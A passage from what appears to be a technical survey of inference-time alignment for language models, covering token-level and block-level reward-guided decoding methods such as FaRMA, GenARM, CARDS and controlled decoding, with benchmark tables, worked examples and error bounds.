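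These scorers learn from a particular base model's rollouts, so changing the base model requires new data and retraining. A scorer that returns one number per text must also run separately for each candidate token.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

FaRMA, Rashid and colleagues' method, addresses both the computation per candidate and the choice of training target. Its reward model has the architecture of an ordinary language model, so one pass over the prefix gives a score for the prefix extended by each token in the vocabulary. The decoder multiplies these scores by a weight, adds them to the base model's log-probabilities, and samples from the most likely candidates.

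Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of finished responses. The other asks each prefix to score as high as its best one-token extension:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[V(x,y_{1:i}) - \max_{y_{i+1}} V(x,y_{1:i+1})\Big]^2.$$

Training applies this second loss to prefixes of the preferred responses. If the condition held at every prefix, one could apply it repeatedly until the response ended, so each prefix would score as high as the best finished response that begins with it. The loss has the same form as in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. It requires the maximum score over all possible next tokens, which this model computes in a single pass, while a conventional reward model would need one pass for every token in the vocabulary.

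This condition guarantees that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best response (Theorem 3 of the paper). Controlled decoding offers no such guarantee, as the prefixes A and B show (Theorem 2). Neither does PARGS, the earlier method that gives prefixes the labels of finished responses (Theorem 1). In the counterexample for PARGS, the best response wins its only comparison, but two poor responses that begin the same way as it lose theirs. PARGS then gives that shared opening only a one-in-three chance of being preferred to its rival.

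The guarantee depends on eliminating errors that taking a maximum tends to select. At any position, most of the vocabulary never appears in the training data, so the model's scores for those tokens are guesses. If the guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest error among 100,000 tokens averages about 2.2, and the second loss carries it into the earlier prefix's score. The decoder considers only tokens that are likely under the base model, but the maximum in training is taken over the whole vocabulary.

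Rashid and colleagues compared FaRMA with other methods on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), using Llama 3.2 1B as the base model, and on HH-RLHF dialogue, using Pythia 2.8B. A separate reward model for finished responses scored the outputs. The table gives the average reward and the total generation time for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses. CARDS samples short segments and keeps those that an ordinary reward model scores highly enough.

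| Method | Summaries: reward | Minutes | Dialogue: reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

The clearest result is speed. On summaries, Rashid and colleagues report that FaRMA took an average of 2.99 seconds per response, compared with 19.4 seconds for existing token-level methods. FaRMA called the reward model about 53 times per summary, once for each token, while ARGS called it about 597 times. On dialogue, ten FaRMA responses to the same prompt overlapped less with each other than ten from the base model did, and far less than ten from CARDS.

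The quality results are less certain. Each average has a standard error between 0.12 and 0.22. FaRMA's lead over PARGS is about twice the standard error of the difference on summaries, but less than one standard error on dialogue. With stricter thresholds, CARDS took longer but scored well above FaRMA, reaching a reward of 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on dialogue in 50 minutes. The comparison leaves out best-of-N because CARDS had beaten it in earlier work.

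The results also do not settle what a prefix score should measure. FaRMA beat controlled decoding on both tasks, but the two methods differ in training data and architecture as well as target. The paper does not include a fair test, which would train the same one-pass model once towards the average and once towards the maximum.

Training FaRMA's summary scorer took 70 minutes on four A40 graphics processors, or 4.7 processor-hours. Training the language model with DPO took 150 minutes on one A40, or 2.5 processor-hours, because DPO updated only a small set of added weights. In this set-up, someone free to change the model could have trained it with DPO using less compute and then generated text at full speed. FaRMA makes more sense when the base model has to stay frozen.

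### A reward made of token probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, also use a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, but they need neither rollouts nor a second loss. They write the reward of a response as the log-probability that a second language model, $\pi_r$, gives it:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t}\log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term serves as the score of one token. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, with the sums multiplied by a constant $\beta_r$. To generate a token, the system samples in proportion to

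$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in this form without changing the preferences or the tilted target, even though log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. Subtracting $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from a reward $r$, where $z$ runs over all responses to the prompt, gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The preferences and the target stay the same because the subtracted number is the same for every response to a prompt.

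The theorem concerns whole responses, so the token-by-token rule can still miss the tilted target. A perfectly trained $\pi_r$ scores a prefix by summing $e^r$ over all its continuations, with equal weight on each, however unlikely the base model is to write it. This does no harm in the two-token example, because the base model is equally likely to write each response. But suppose the base model followed a with b only 10% of the time. At β = 1, 64% of responses drawn from the tilted target would then start with a. With GenARM (at $\beta_r$ = 1), the share would still be 83%, because $\pi_r$ doesn't depend on the base model's probabilities.

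*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan et al., 2024) avoids this mismatch by defining the reward as β times the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference model. The training data can be preference pairs or pass/fail labels for finished solutions. An identity that Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO implies that this quantity, computed over the tokens up to a given point, is the soft value of that prefix under the learned reward, minus a constant that depends on the prompt.

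The log-ratios weight continuations by their probability under the reference model, so the scores suit that model best. When the reference model is also the base model, multiplying its probabilities by the ratio gives back the trained model, so one could sample from the trained model directly. The scores are more useful for ranking steps in a search or for guiding a different base model. GenARM trains $\pi_r$ without a reference model, which makes $\pi_r$ easy to combine with several base models, as long as they share its vocabulary.

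### How well GenARM works

For their main test, Xu and colleagues used the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model from *ARGS* and trained a 7B reward model on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared responses for 300 prompts. Transfer-Q, one of the baselines, extends each of 10 candidate tokens by 20 tokens and scores the results with an ordinary reward model.

| GenARM against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
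| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

With 300 prompts, the difference between win and loss rates has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the comparison shows no clear difference between GenARM and DPO. GenARM clearly beat the methods that apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Training its reward model took 12,162 seconds, 4% longer than training an ordinary one of the same size.

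Generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds with GenARM, 7.74 with ARGS, 87 with CARDS and 131 with Transfer-Q. The gap between GenARM and ARGS is surprisingly small compared with the measurements for FaRMA, where scoring candidates one by one took more than six times as long as a single pass. The two papers used different models and hardware. A program that scores ten candidates in parallel and reuses its stored calculations for the prefix can probably avoid most of the extra time, so the benefit of one-pass scoring depends heavily on the software.

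GenARM needs two 7B models to match one DPO-trained 7B model, so it is more attractive when the base model is too large to train. Xu and colleagues trained a 7B reward model on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the outputs with answers from the unguided 7B model on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and an automatic judge. At 70B, guidance closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model and its DPO-trained version. They also tested ARGS, but it produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, and they had to lower the weight to 0.4.

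GenARM also won every direct comparison with best-of-16, which generates sixteen full responses from the base model and uses an ordinary 7B reward model to choose one. But when the judge compared each method's answers with GPT-4's and corrected for length, best-of-16 scored higher than GenARM and even the DPO-trained 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the length correction, which favours the short answers that best-of-16 selected, but the result leaves GenARM's advantage in quality less clear than its saving in computation.

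### Several preferences, images and preferences in words

A system can combine several token-level rewards by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power that sets its weight. Xu and colleagues trained one GenARM scorer for helpfulness and one for harmlessness and changed the balance between them without further training. Each added preference requires more computation, because every scorer has to run for every token.

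*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate scorers with a single one that takes the desired preference weights as an input. A small added network turns these weights into a scale and a shift for the scorer's internal features. During training, the weights vary at random, and the loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss for each preference with one for the weighted mixture. With three preferences and a 13B base model, generating 128 tokens took 8.69 seconds with UniARM and 18.61 seconds with three GenARM scorers.

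On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, UniARM also offered better trade-offs than GenARM and PARM, an earlier single-scorer method. Its hypervolume, which measures how large a range of reward combinations a method can match or beat, was 129, compared with 98 for GenARM and 109 for PARM. However, the reward models that scored the test outputs had also supplied the training labels, so the figures don't measure whether people would prefer the responses.

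*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies GenARM's loss to models that answer questions about images. The preference pairs are generated automatically. The model answers the same question about several altered copies of an image and merges the answers into one, which is treated as preferred over its answer for the original image. No person or independent check judged the pairs, so the scorer learns to favour merged answers whether or not they are more accurate. A 1.5B scorer trained on these pairs in 0.4 hours guided a larger model and improved its score by 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image. The scorer and the base model can have different vocabularies, because the method converts the scorer's most likely tokens to text and splits that text again with the base model's tokeniser.

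Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use a score with a similar form but train nothing. The user describes a preference in words, and the base model computes the log-probability of a response with and without that description in the prompt. If these are $\ell_p$ and $\ell_0$, the score (without discounting) is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_0 + \lambda\,\ell_p,$$

where λ above 1 gives the preference more weight than the base model does by itself. Suppose a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. A response that suggests a game has $\ell_0 = -40$ and $\ell_p = -41$, and one that suggests a study group has −46 and −43. At λ = 1, the game wins by −41 to −43. At λ = 2, the study group wins by −40 to −42. Zhang and colleagues use the score to choose among finished responses and to select branches in a search. It requires no feedback data, but it also can't learn anything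 from feedback. It works only for preferences that the user can put into words and that the base model already understands.

### Labelling steps instead of responses

The trained scorers described so far infer the value of a prefix from feedback on the finished response. The alternative is to collect feedback on individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people mark the steps of mathematical solutions up to the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels. A process reward model trained on such labels uses a simple classification loss, and each label applies to a specific step. This approach takes annotators' time and requires text that divides into steps people can judge separately, as a proof does but a joke or a condolence letter mostly doesn't.

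Step labels also differ from prefix values because they rate whether a step is valid, rather than how likely the base model is to succeed from there. A valid step towards a dead end should get a good label, although the base model will probably fail from that point. If the model makes a mistake that it usually notices and corrects, the step should get a bad label even though the chance of success may still be high. The prefix value is the better guide for generating correct final answers, and step labels are better when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

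Automatic step labels lose that advantage but save annotators' time. In *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model completes a partial solution several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known answer. One labelling rule records the share of completions that succeed, which estimates the prefix value when the score is pass/fail. Another marks a step as good if any completion succeeds, the same idea as FaRMA's best completion. Its labels depend strongly on the number of completions. If the model succeeds from a given step 5% of the time, this rule marks the step as good 34% of the time with eight completions and 96% of the time with 64.

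## Guiding generation token by token or block by block

A trained prefix scorer affects the response only when a decoder uses it to choose text. The simplest decoders build the response in one pass, using the scores to pick each token or short block and never revising earlier choices.

### The one-pass procedure

For single tokens, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the base model on the prefix and keep the k most likely next tokens.
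2. Score the prefix extended by each of these candidates.
3. Multiply each candidate's base probability by its estimated prefix value.
4. Divide the products by their sum, so that they add up to one.
5. Sample a token from the result, add it to the prefix and return to step 1.

Suppose the base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their prefix values are 1, 2 and 4. The products are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing them by their sum, 1.6, gives new probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The third token becomes 2.5 times as likely but is still the least likely, because its base probability was so low. If the scorer returns a soft value S instead, step 3 multiplies each base probability by $e^{S/\beta}$.

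The sum of 1.6 is also the average value of the prefixes after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If no other tokens are possible, the current prefix must also have a value of 1.6. If a scorer had given it a value of 2 one step earlier, its scores would be inconsistent, and such inconsistencies add up over a long response.

Guidance can affect only the k candidates that the decoder keeps. A token with a base probability of 0.001 and a prefix value of 1,000 would have a product of 1, higher than any of the three candidates above, but a decoder with k = 3 would exclude it.

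### Scorer calls and access

When guiding a 128-token response token by token, with 40 candidates per token, a scorer that rates one text at a time runs 5,120 times, while the base model runs 128 times. Scorers that rate the whole vocabulary in one pass, such as FaRMA and GenARM, run 128 times. When guiding block by block, the scorer runs once per candidate block. With four blocks and eight candidates for each, it runs 32 times, but the base model has to generate eight times as many tokens.

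The token-level procedure needs the base model's probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next. The scorer and the base model normally also have to share a vocabulary. Many commercial interfaces don't give enough access for this procedure because they return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens.

Rejection sampling does not need the missing probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that draws one token from the base model, accepts it with a probability proportional to its prefix value, and draws again after a rejection. In the example, the largest value is 4, so the sampler accepts the three tokens with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1. It accepts 40% of draws, and the accepted tokens have exactly the shares 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The interface must still let the sampler continue a given text from an exact point.

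The sampler also needs an upper limit on the prefix value. A limit that covers every possible reward is safe but can be so high that the sampler rejects almost everything. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a second function to predict a smaller upper limit from the current state. The next score exceeds this limit with a probability of at most δ. A smaller δ makes the output more accurate but requires more draws. With a fixed prompt and a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several rounds, their method matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries to the model. Their theory also covers models that write token by token.

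Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, point out that adding the chosen text to the prompt after each step and having the model reread everything can split the text into different tokens, for instance around spaces, and so change the next-token probabilities. Their system keeps the model's stored calculations for the prefix (its key-value cache) from one step to the next, so the model continues from the same internal state.

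### Controlled decoding

Controlled decoding works with tokens or with blocks. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer V to predict the average reward that the base model will earn from a prefix. One version, CD-FUDGE, learns from the rewards of finished responses, and the other, CD-Q, from the scorer's own predictions one token later. The token-level rule is

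$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{1:t})},$$

where λ plays the role of 1/β. Theorem 2.1 of the paper shows that this rule is optimal for an objective that covers one token at a time: λ times the gain in average reward from that token, minus the KL divergence for that token. The derivation is the one that led to the tilted target, with a token in place of a response.

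The rule does not reproduce the tilted target because V is an average reward, not a soft value. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level formulation is more restrictive than the usual RLHF objective.

The block version samples K blocks of M tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats this until the response ends. It needs no token probabilities and has no λ, so K and M set the strength of the guidance. For a response of L tokens, the divergence from the base model is at most

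$$\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\frac{L}{M},$$

which is the best-of-N bound multiplied by the number of blocks. A user can start reading after the first M tokens, whereas best-of-N shows nothing until all the responses are complete.

With response length as the reward, choosing among six candidates per block gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. The bound on divergence is 0.96 nats per block for K = 6 and 2.93 nats in total for best-of-50, so the two bounds are about equal after three blocks. Generating six candidates for each of three blocks takes as much generation as six full responses.

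Mudgal and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model as the base model and compared methods by how much reward each gained for a given KL divergence. For the two rewards based on human preferences, they used a larger PaLM 2 model to judge each method's outputs against the base model's.

| Reward | Guidance by tokens | Guidance by blocks (CD-Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Better than PPO and DPO | As good as best-of-N |
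| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Little or no better than the trained models | Much better than PPO, worse than best-of-N |
| Summary quality | Not tested | Better than IPO (a relative of DPO), worse than best-of-N |

Length is an unusually easy reward because it contains no noise. On human preferences, the scorers were less accurate even on finished text, identifying the preferred of two responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Best-of-N has an advantage here because it uses that reward model directly. Shen and colleagues similarly report that, in their experiments, guidance during generation helped most when a program could check the reward, while training the model worked better for noisier, subjective rewards.

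The scorer also worked with base models it was not trained for. Mudgal and colleagues applied a scorer trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model to two larger ones, testing length on one and helpfulness and harmlessness on the other. Block-by-block guidance performed about as well as best-of-N in both tests. All three models belong to the same family and may continue a prefix in similar ways, so the result is weaker evidence about unrelated models.

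Developers can also guide a model already trained on preferences. Sampling eight candidates per block from a DPO-trained model gave about the same trade-off as sampling 32 from the base model. But with four candidates, guiding the DPO-trained model block by block was no better than running best-of-4 on it.

Mudgal and colleagues also combined two scorers during generation. Guiding the model towards helpful and harmless responses made its responses longer. Adding a length penalty removed this effect but lowered the win rate, so part of the original gain may have depended on length.

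### Rejecting segments with an ordinary reward model

Blocks of a fixed length can end in the middle of a phrase, where an ordinary reward model's score may be meaningless. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CARDS, which chooses end points using the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Li and colleagues hope this will make a specially trained scorer unnecessary. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11 nats, while the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the earlier example have an entropy of 0.90. Language models tend to be fairly certain within a phrase and less certain at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment just before a token whose entropy exceeds a threshold, or when the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens.

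The reward model then scores the response so far, including the new segment. If the score is r, CARDS accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}\right\}.$$

After a rejection, it samples another segment from the same point. Longer prefixes tend to get higher scores, so the threshold τ starts slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone and rises steadily towards the reward the user wants for the finished response. With τ = 5 and β = 1, the system always accepts a segment with a score of 5 or more. It accepts a segment with a score of 4 about 37% of the time and one with a score of 2 about 5%.

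CARDS is faster than exact rejection sampling, which would set the threshold at the highest possible score and reject far more segments. But it is also less discriminating, treating scores of 5 and 8 as equally acceptable.

The table shows the average number of model calls per response and the total time for 100 responses, with a LLaMA-7B base model and prompts from HH-RLHF.

| Method | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes |
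|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

Best-of-20 and ARGS take about equally long, although best-of-20 uses nearly all its calls for generation and ARGS uses nearly all of its calls for scoring. CARDS generated about six and a half times as many tokens as a 128-token response contains, in proposals of about 21 tokens each. CARDS must accept one segment before starting the next, whereas best-of-20 can generate all its responses at once, so CARDS could lose its advantage in waiting time if enough spare hardware is available.

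The gain in quality is harder to judge because the reward model that guided CARDS also scored its output. With LLaMA-7B, CARDS reached an average reward of 8.30, compared with 7.65 for best-of-20, and GPT-4 also rated its responses higher (6.28 against 5.80). With Mistral-7B, the average reward was 12.49 for CARDS and 7.61 for best-of-N, but GPT-4's ratings were much closer, at 7.65 and 7.45. Much of that increase in reward was probably specific to the reward model.

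Li and colleagues report that an ordinary reward model is almost as accurate on unfinished responses as on finished ones when the unfinished responses end at their segment boundaries. Nikulkov found such models close to chance when he cut responses in half. The position of the cut may explain part of this difference, but the reward models and data also differed. Anyone planning to use CARDS should therefore test the reward model on its segments first.

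### Giving the first blocks more candidates

The number of candidates can vary from block to block. Quamar and colleagues keep the block length fixed and divide a fixed total number of candidates unevenly among the blocks. For a four-block response, sampling 120 candidate blocks takes as much generation as sampling 30 full responses. An even schedule samples 30 candidates for each block, while a schedule that halves the number each time samples 64, 32, 16 and 8.

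They compared a decaying schedule with best-of-30 on eight models and four tasks at equal compute. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's output beat the unguided model's. The decaying schedule had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Its lead ranged from about one percentage point on some sentiment tests to more than 23 points for Mistral-7B on school mathematics, where it won 77.2% of the time and best-of-30 won 53.7%.

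These comparisons mostly show the advantage of working in blocks. The schedule itself made less difference. In a version that keeps several partial responses, win rates for four models were 79–86% with a decaying schedule, 76–83% with an even one and 73–78% with a growing one. For DeepSeek-7B on harmful questions, however, the growing schedule had a higher average reward (0.22) than the even one (0.20), and the decaying schedule had the highest (0.23).

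Quamar and colleagues justify the decaying schedule by the spread of scores among candidates. The variance fell by more than 75% from the first block to the fourth, so later choices affect the score less. But this alone doesn't justify such a steep decline. If each block added an independent, normally distributed amount to the reward, the best number of candidates would be roughly proportional to the standard deviation. The first block would then need about twice as many candidates as the fourth, but the schedule gives it eight times as many. In their tests, the best schedules gave each block 40–60% as many candidates as the one before. The opening may therefore matter for other reasons, such as determining whether the model refuses a harmful request.

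### How long a block should be

A block of one token allows the finest control, and a block as long as the response turns blockwise selection into best-of-N. Longer blocks usually make the scores more reliable because the candidates differ more. Suppose each token shifts the soft value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 0.3. For candidates that differ in one token, the correlation between scores and true soft values is 0.32. Over 32 tokens, the standard deviation of the candidates' soft values grows to 0.57, and the correlation rises to 0.88.

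Longer blocks also make good candidates rarer, and a scorer can only select from the candidates the base model generates. If the base model gets each token right 90% of the time, it gets all 32 tokens of a block right only 3.4% of the time, and a set of eight candidate blocks includes at least one with no errors 24% of the time.

An experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues shows both effects. They trained a small language model on strings of matching round and square brackets, then gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of these attempts and used it to guide the model's choice among 32 candidates for each block. One decoder always took the highest-scoring candidate, and the other chose at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen.

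| Block length in tokens | Highest score: correct | Distinct correct answers | Random by score: correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 1 | 54.6% | 129 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 2 | 59.6% | 130 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 25 | 64.5% | 140 |
| 8 | 89.9% | 70 | 69.3% | 132 |
| 16 | 58.4% | 130 | 58.0% | 137 |

A block of 16 tokens covers almost the whole completion. The chance that 32 attempts include a correct one is $1 - 0.972^{32}$, or 60%, so at this block length both decoders came close to the limit set by the base model. With shorter blocks, the decoder that chose at random had to make more choices, each of which could go wrong, and it did best with blocks of eight. The other decoder was right more than 90% of the time with blocks of up to four tokens, but with single tokens it always produced the same correct answer. That may be acceptable when one correct answer is enough,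 but not when generating varied test cases.

Mudgal and colleagues also found that shorter blocks gave worse trade-offs between win rate and divergence on dialogue. They tested no block longer than 32 tokens because longer blocks would have eliminated the saving over best-of-N. The best length depends on the scorer and the base model, so a few lengths are worth testing at equal compute.

### How small scorer errors add up

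A scorer can score every prefix almost correctly and still lead a one-pass decoder far from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues show this in their Example 3.1 with the earlier rule about three equally likely tokens, where a response passes if it contains no c. Under the target, a and b each have probability 0.5 at each step. Suppose the scorer overvalues every prefix that ends in a by 10% and is otherwise exact. The decoder then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524.

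In 100 tokens, the decoder writes 52.4 a's on average instead of 50. The count normally has a standard deviation of 5, so the shift is about half a standard deviation, and a single response would look normal. In 10,000 tokens, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so the shift is nearly five standard deviations. The total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, rises from 0.19 to 0.98.

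Every response still passes, because the scorer assigns zero to any prefix that contains c. Only the distribution of responses is wrong, so checking the pass rate would not detect the error.

In Example 3.2, a score that arrives one step late gives no guidance. The base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, while the target makes each token a one with probability 0.73. The scorer returns the correct value of the prefix without its last token. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and the decoder samples exactly like the base model.

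Such a scorer would look good in a test on separately sampled prefixes of 50 tokens, because it accounts correctly for 49 of them. It would also work well with longer blocks. If the decoder sampled ten-token blocks exactly in proportion to their scores, nine tokens in each block would follow the target, and the overall share of ones would be 71%.

To see how errors combine in general, let $\hat V$ be the scorer's estimate of the prefix value. Let $A(x,y_{<t})$ be the average of $\hat V$ over the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At each step, the one-pass decoder multiplies the base probability by $\hat V(x,y_{1:t})/A(x,y_{<t})$. Multiplying these factors over a whole response and rearranging gives

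$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\hat V(x,y)}{\hat V(x)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat V(x,y_{<t})}{A(x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the scorer is right about finished responses, the part before the product is proportional to the tilted target. The product combines all the mismatches between a prefix's score and the average score one step later. In Example 3.1, these mismatches make a response with 60 a's and 40 b's 2.3 times as likely as it should be.

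Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, bound the effect of these contradictions. They define the Bellman error ε as the smallest number for which $\hat V$ and $A$ never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The scorer that gave the prefix in the first example a value of 2 instead of 1.6 has an ε of at least 0.25. Their Theorem 4.3 states that after t steps, the total variation distance between the decoder's output and the distribution that the scores define is at most

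$$2t\varepsilon.$$

Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 after 100 steps requires ε to be at most 0.0005. The bound covers the worst case, so it can be far larger than the actual distance. In Example 3.1, ε is about 0.05, which gives a bound of about 10 after 100 tokens. The distance can never exceed 1, and in this example it is about 0.19.

Zhu and Lu also prove that more elaborate methods cannot always avoid the problem. In the worst case, any method that can only sample from the base model and query the scorer needs computation that grows at least in proportion to $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ for a response of T steps. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 570 for 100 steps and about $4 \times 10^{27}$ for 1,000. It stays below 2 if ε is no larger than 1/T, so keeping it small requires a more consistent scorer as responses get longer. Example 3.1 is milder than this worst case because its scores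 always stay within 10% of the true values, and a decoder that can backtrack corrects the drift.

A bound by Madhow and colleagues uses the average squared error of the soft values instead of the largest contradiction. At β = 1 and with rewards between −B and B, the distance from the tilted target is at most $e^{2B}/2$ times the square root of the sum of these averages over all steps. With B = 1 and a typical error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound is 0.37. At other temperatures, B must limit the rewards divided by β, so a small β makes B large and the bound useless.

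Generating in blocks reduces the accumulation of error because the decoder makes fewer choices. If a scorer is always within 1% of the true prefix value, its Bellman error is at most about 2%, whether a step is a token or a block. The 2tε bound is then 4 for 100 single tokens, which guarantees nothing, but 0.2 for five blocks of 20 tokens, provided that the decoder samples blocks in proportion to their scores.

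### Why log-ratio scorers escape the amplification

Some scorers cannot contradict themselves. Take a scorer that rates a prefix by the ratio of its probability under a trained model $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under the base model:

$$\hat V(x,y_{1:t}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{1:t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t} \mid x)}.$$

When we average this ratio over the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, the base model's probability for that token cancels. This leaves the ratio for the current prefix times the sum of $\pi_\theta$'s next-token probabilities. That sum is one, so $A$ always equals $\hat V$, and every factor in the product is one.

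Rohatgi and colleagues call such a scorer consistent, meaning that it gives the exact prefix values for some score of finished responses, though perhaps not the intended one. They prove that the error of one-pass sampling then depends on the scorer's own error and does not grow with response length. They suggest this explains earlier findings that consistent scorers guide single tokens better than scorers trained to predict values directly.

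The trained model $\pi_\theta$ can still be wrong. If it writes a with probability 0.524, it drifts in the same way as the decoder in Example 3.1. But its score for a finished response with 60 a's and 40 b's is 2.3 times too high, and training on finished responses can correct an error that large. The scorer in Example 3.1 is never off by more than 10% on any text, so its training gives little sign of the problem.

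This protection holds only when the scorer is used at its original strength with the base model in its denominator. Guided decoding then only reproduces the trained model. With a different base model, or if the ratio is raised to a power to strengthen the guidance, the terms no longer cancel and the contradictions return.

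## Keeping several candidates and undoing choices

A one-pass decoder never changes a token after picking it, so an early mistake stays in the response. A decoder can reduce this risk by developing several partial responses at once, exploring what follows a token before choosing it, or deleting tokens it has already written. All three methods take more computation than a single pass, and how much they help depends on the kind of errors the prefix scorer makes.

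### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number W of partial responses, called beams:

1. Extend each beam by every possible next token, or by several tokens or blocks sampled from the base model.
2. Score all the extended beams with the prefix scorer.
3. Keep the W beams with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the beams are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

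Beam search looks for a single high-scoring response rather than sampling from the tilted target. If the scorer gave each prefix the reward of its best completion, even a single beam would find the best response. But trained scorers usually estimate the average reward over the base model's continuations, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can then fail even when these estimates are exact.

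In their example, the base model generates a string of digits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 20 digits, a string that starts with 1 always gets a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. The average reward after a first digit of 0 is 1/1,024, half the average after a 1, and this ratio holds through the tenth digit. Any beam search with up to 512 beams has therefore discarded every string that starts with 0 by then, and it ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that uses the same scores to draw each string in proportion to its reward starts with 0 a third of the time, and then always gets a reward of 1.

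The example is artificial, and beam search does better than sampling on other problems. But it has also done worse than plain sampling in practice. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search guided by a scorer did better than repeated sampling when the budget was small, but worse as the budget grew. The scorers sometimes ranked wrong partial solutions above right ones, and the search then discarded every right one. Repeated sampling finishes every solution it starts, so it can't lose a correct one this way.

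### Tree search with a critic left over from training

PPO trains a critic alongside the language model, and developers usually discard it afterwards. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!*, use it to guide Monte Carlo tree search. The tree contains the continuations explored so far. Before choosing a token, the system repeats four steps:

1. Starting at the current prefix, move down the tree, choosing at each point the token $v$ with the highest value of

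$$Q(v) + c\,\pi(v)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_v}.$$

2. On reaching a prefix that is not yet in the tree, add it and compute its next-token probabilities.
3. Score the new prefix with the critic.
4. Update the averages $Q$ along the path that led there.

Here $Q(v)$ is the average score found so far after token $v$, and $\pi(v)$ is the trained model's probability for that token. The search has visited the current point $n$ times and taken $v$ from it $n_v$ times. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours probable tokens it has rarely tried. After a fixed number of rounds, the system picks a token according to how often the search took it, then starts again from the longer prefix.

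Suppose the critic gives token a 0.6 and token b 0.5. A one-pass decoder that picks the higher score would choose token a. If a search then tries two continuations of token a and each scores only 0.3, the average of token a's three scores is 0.4, and later rounds explore token b instead.

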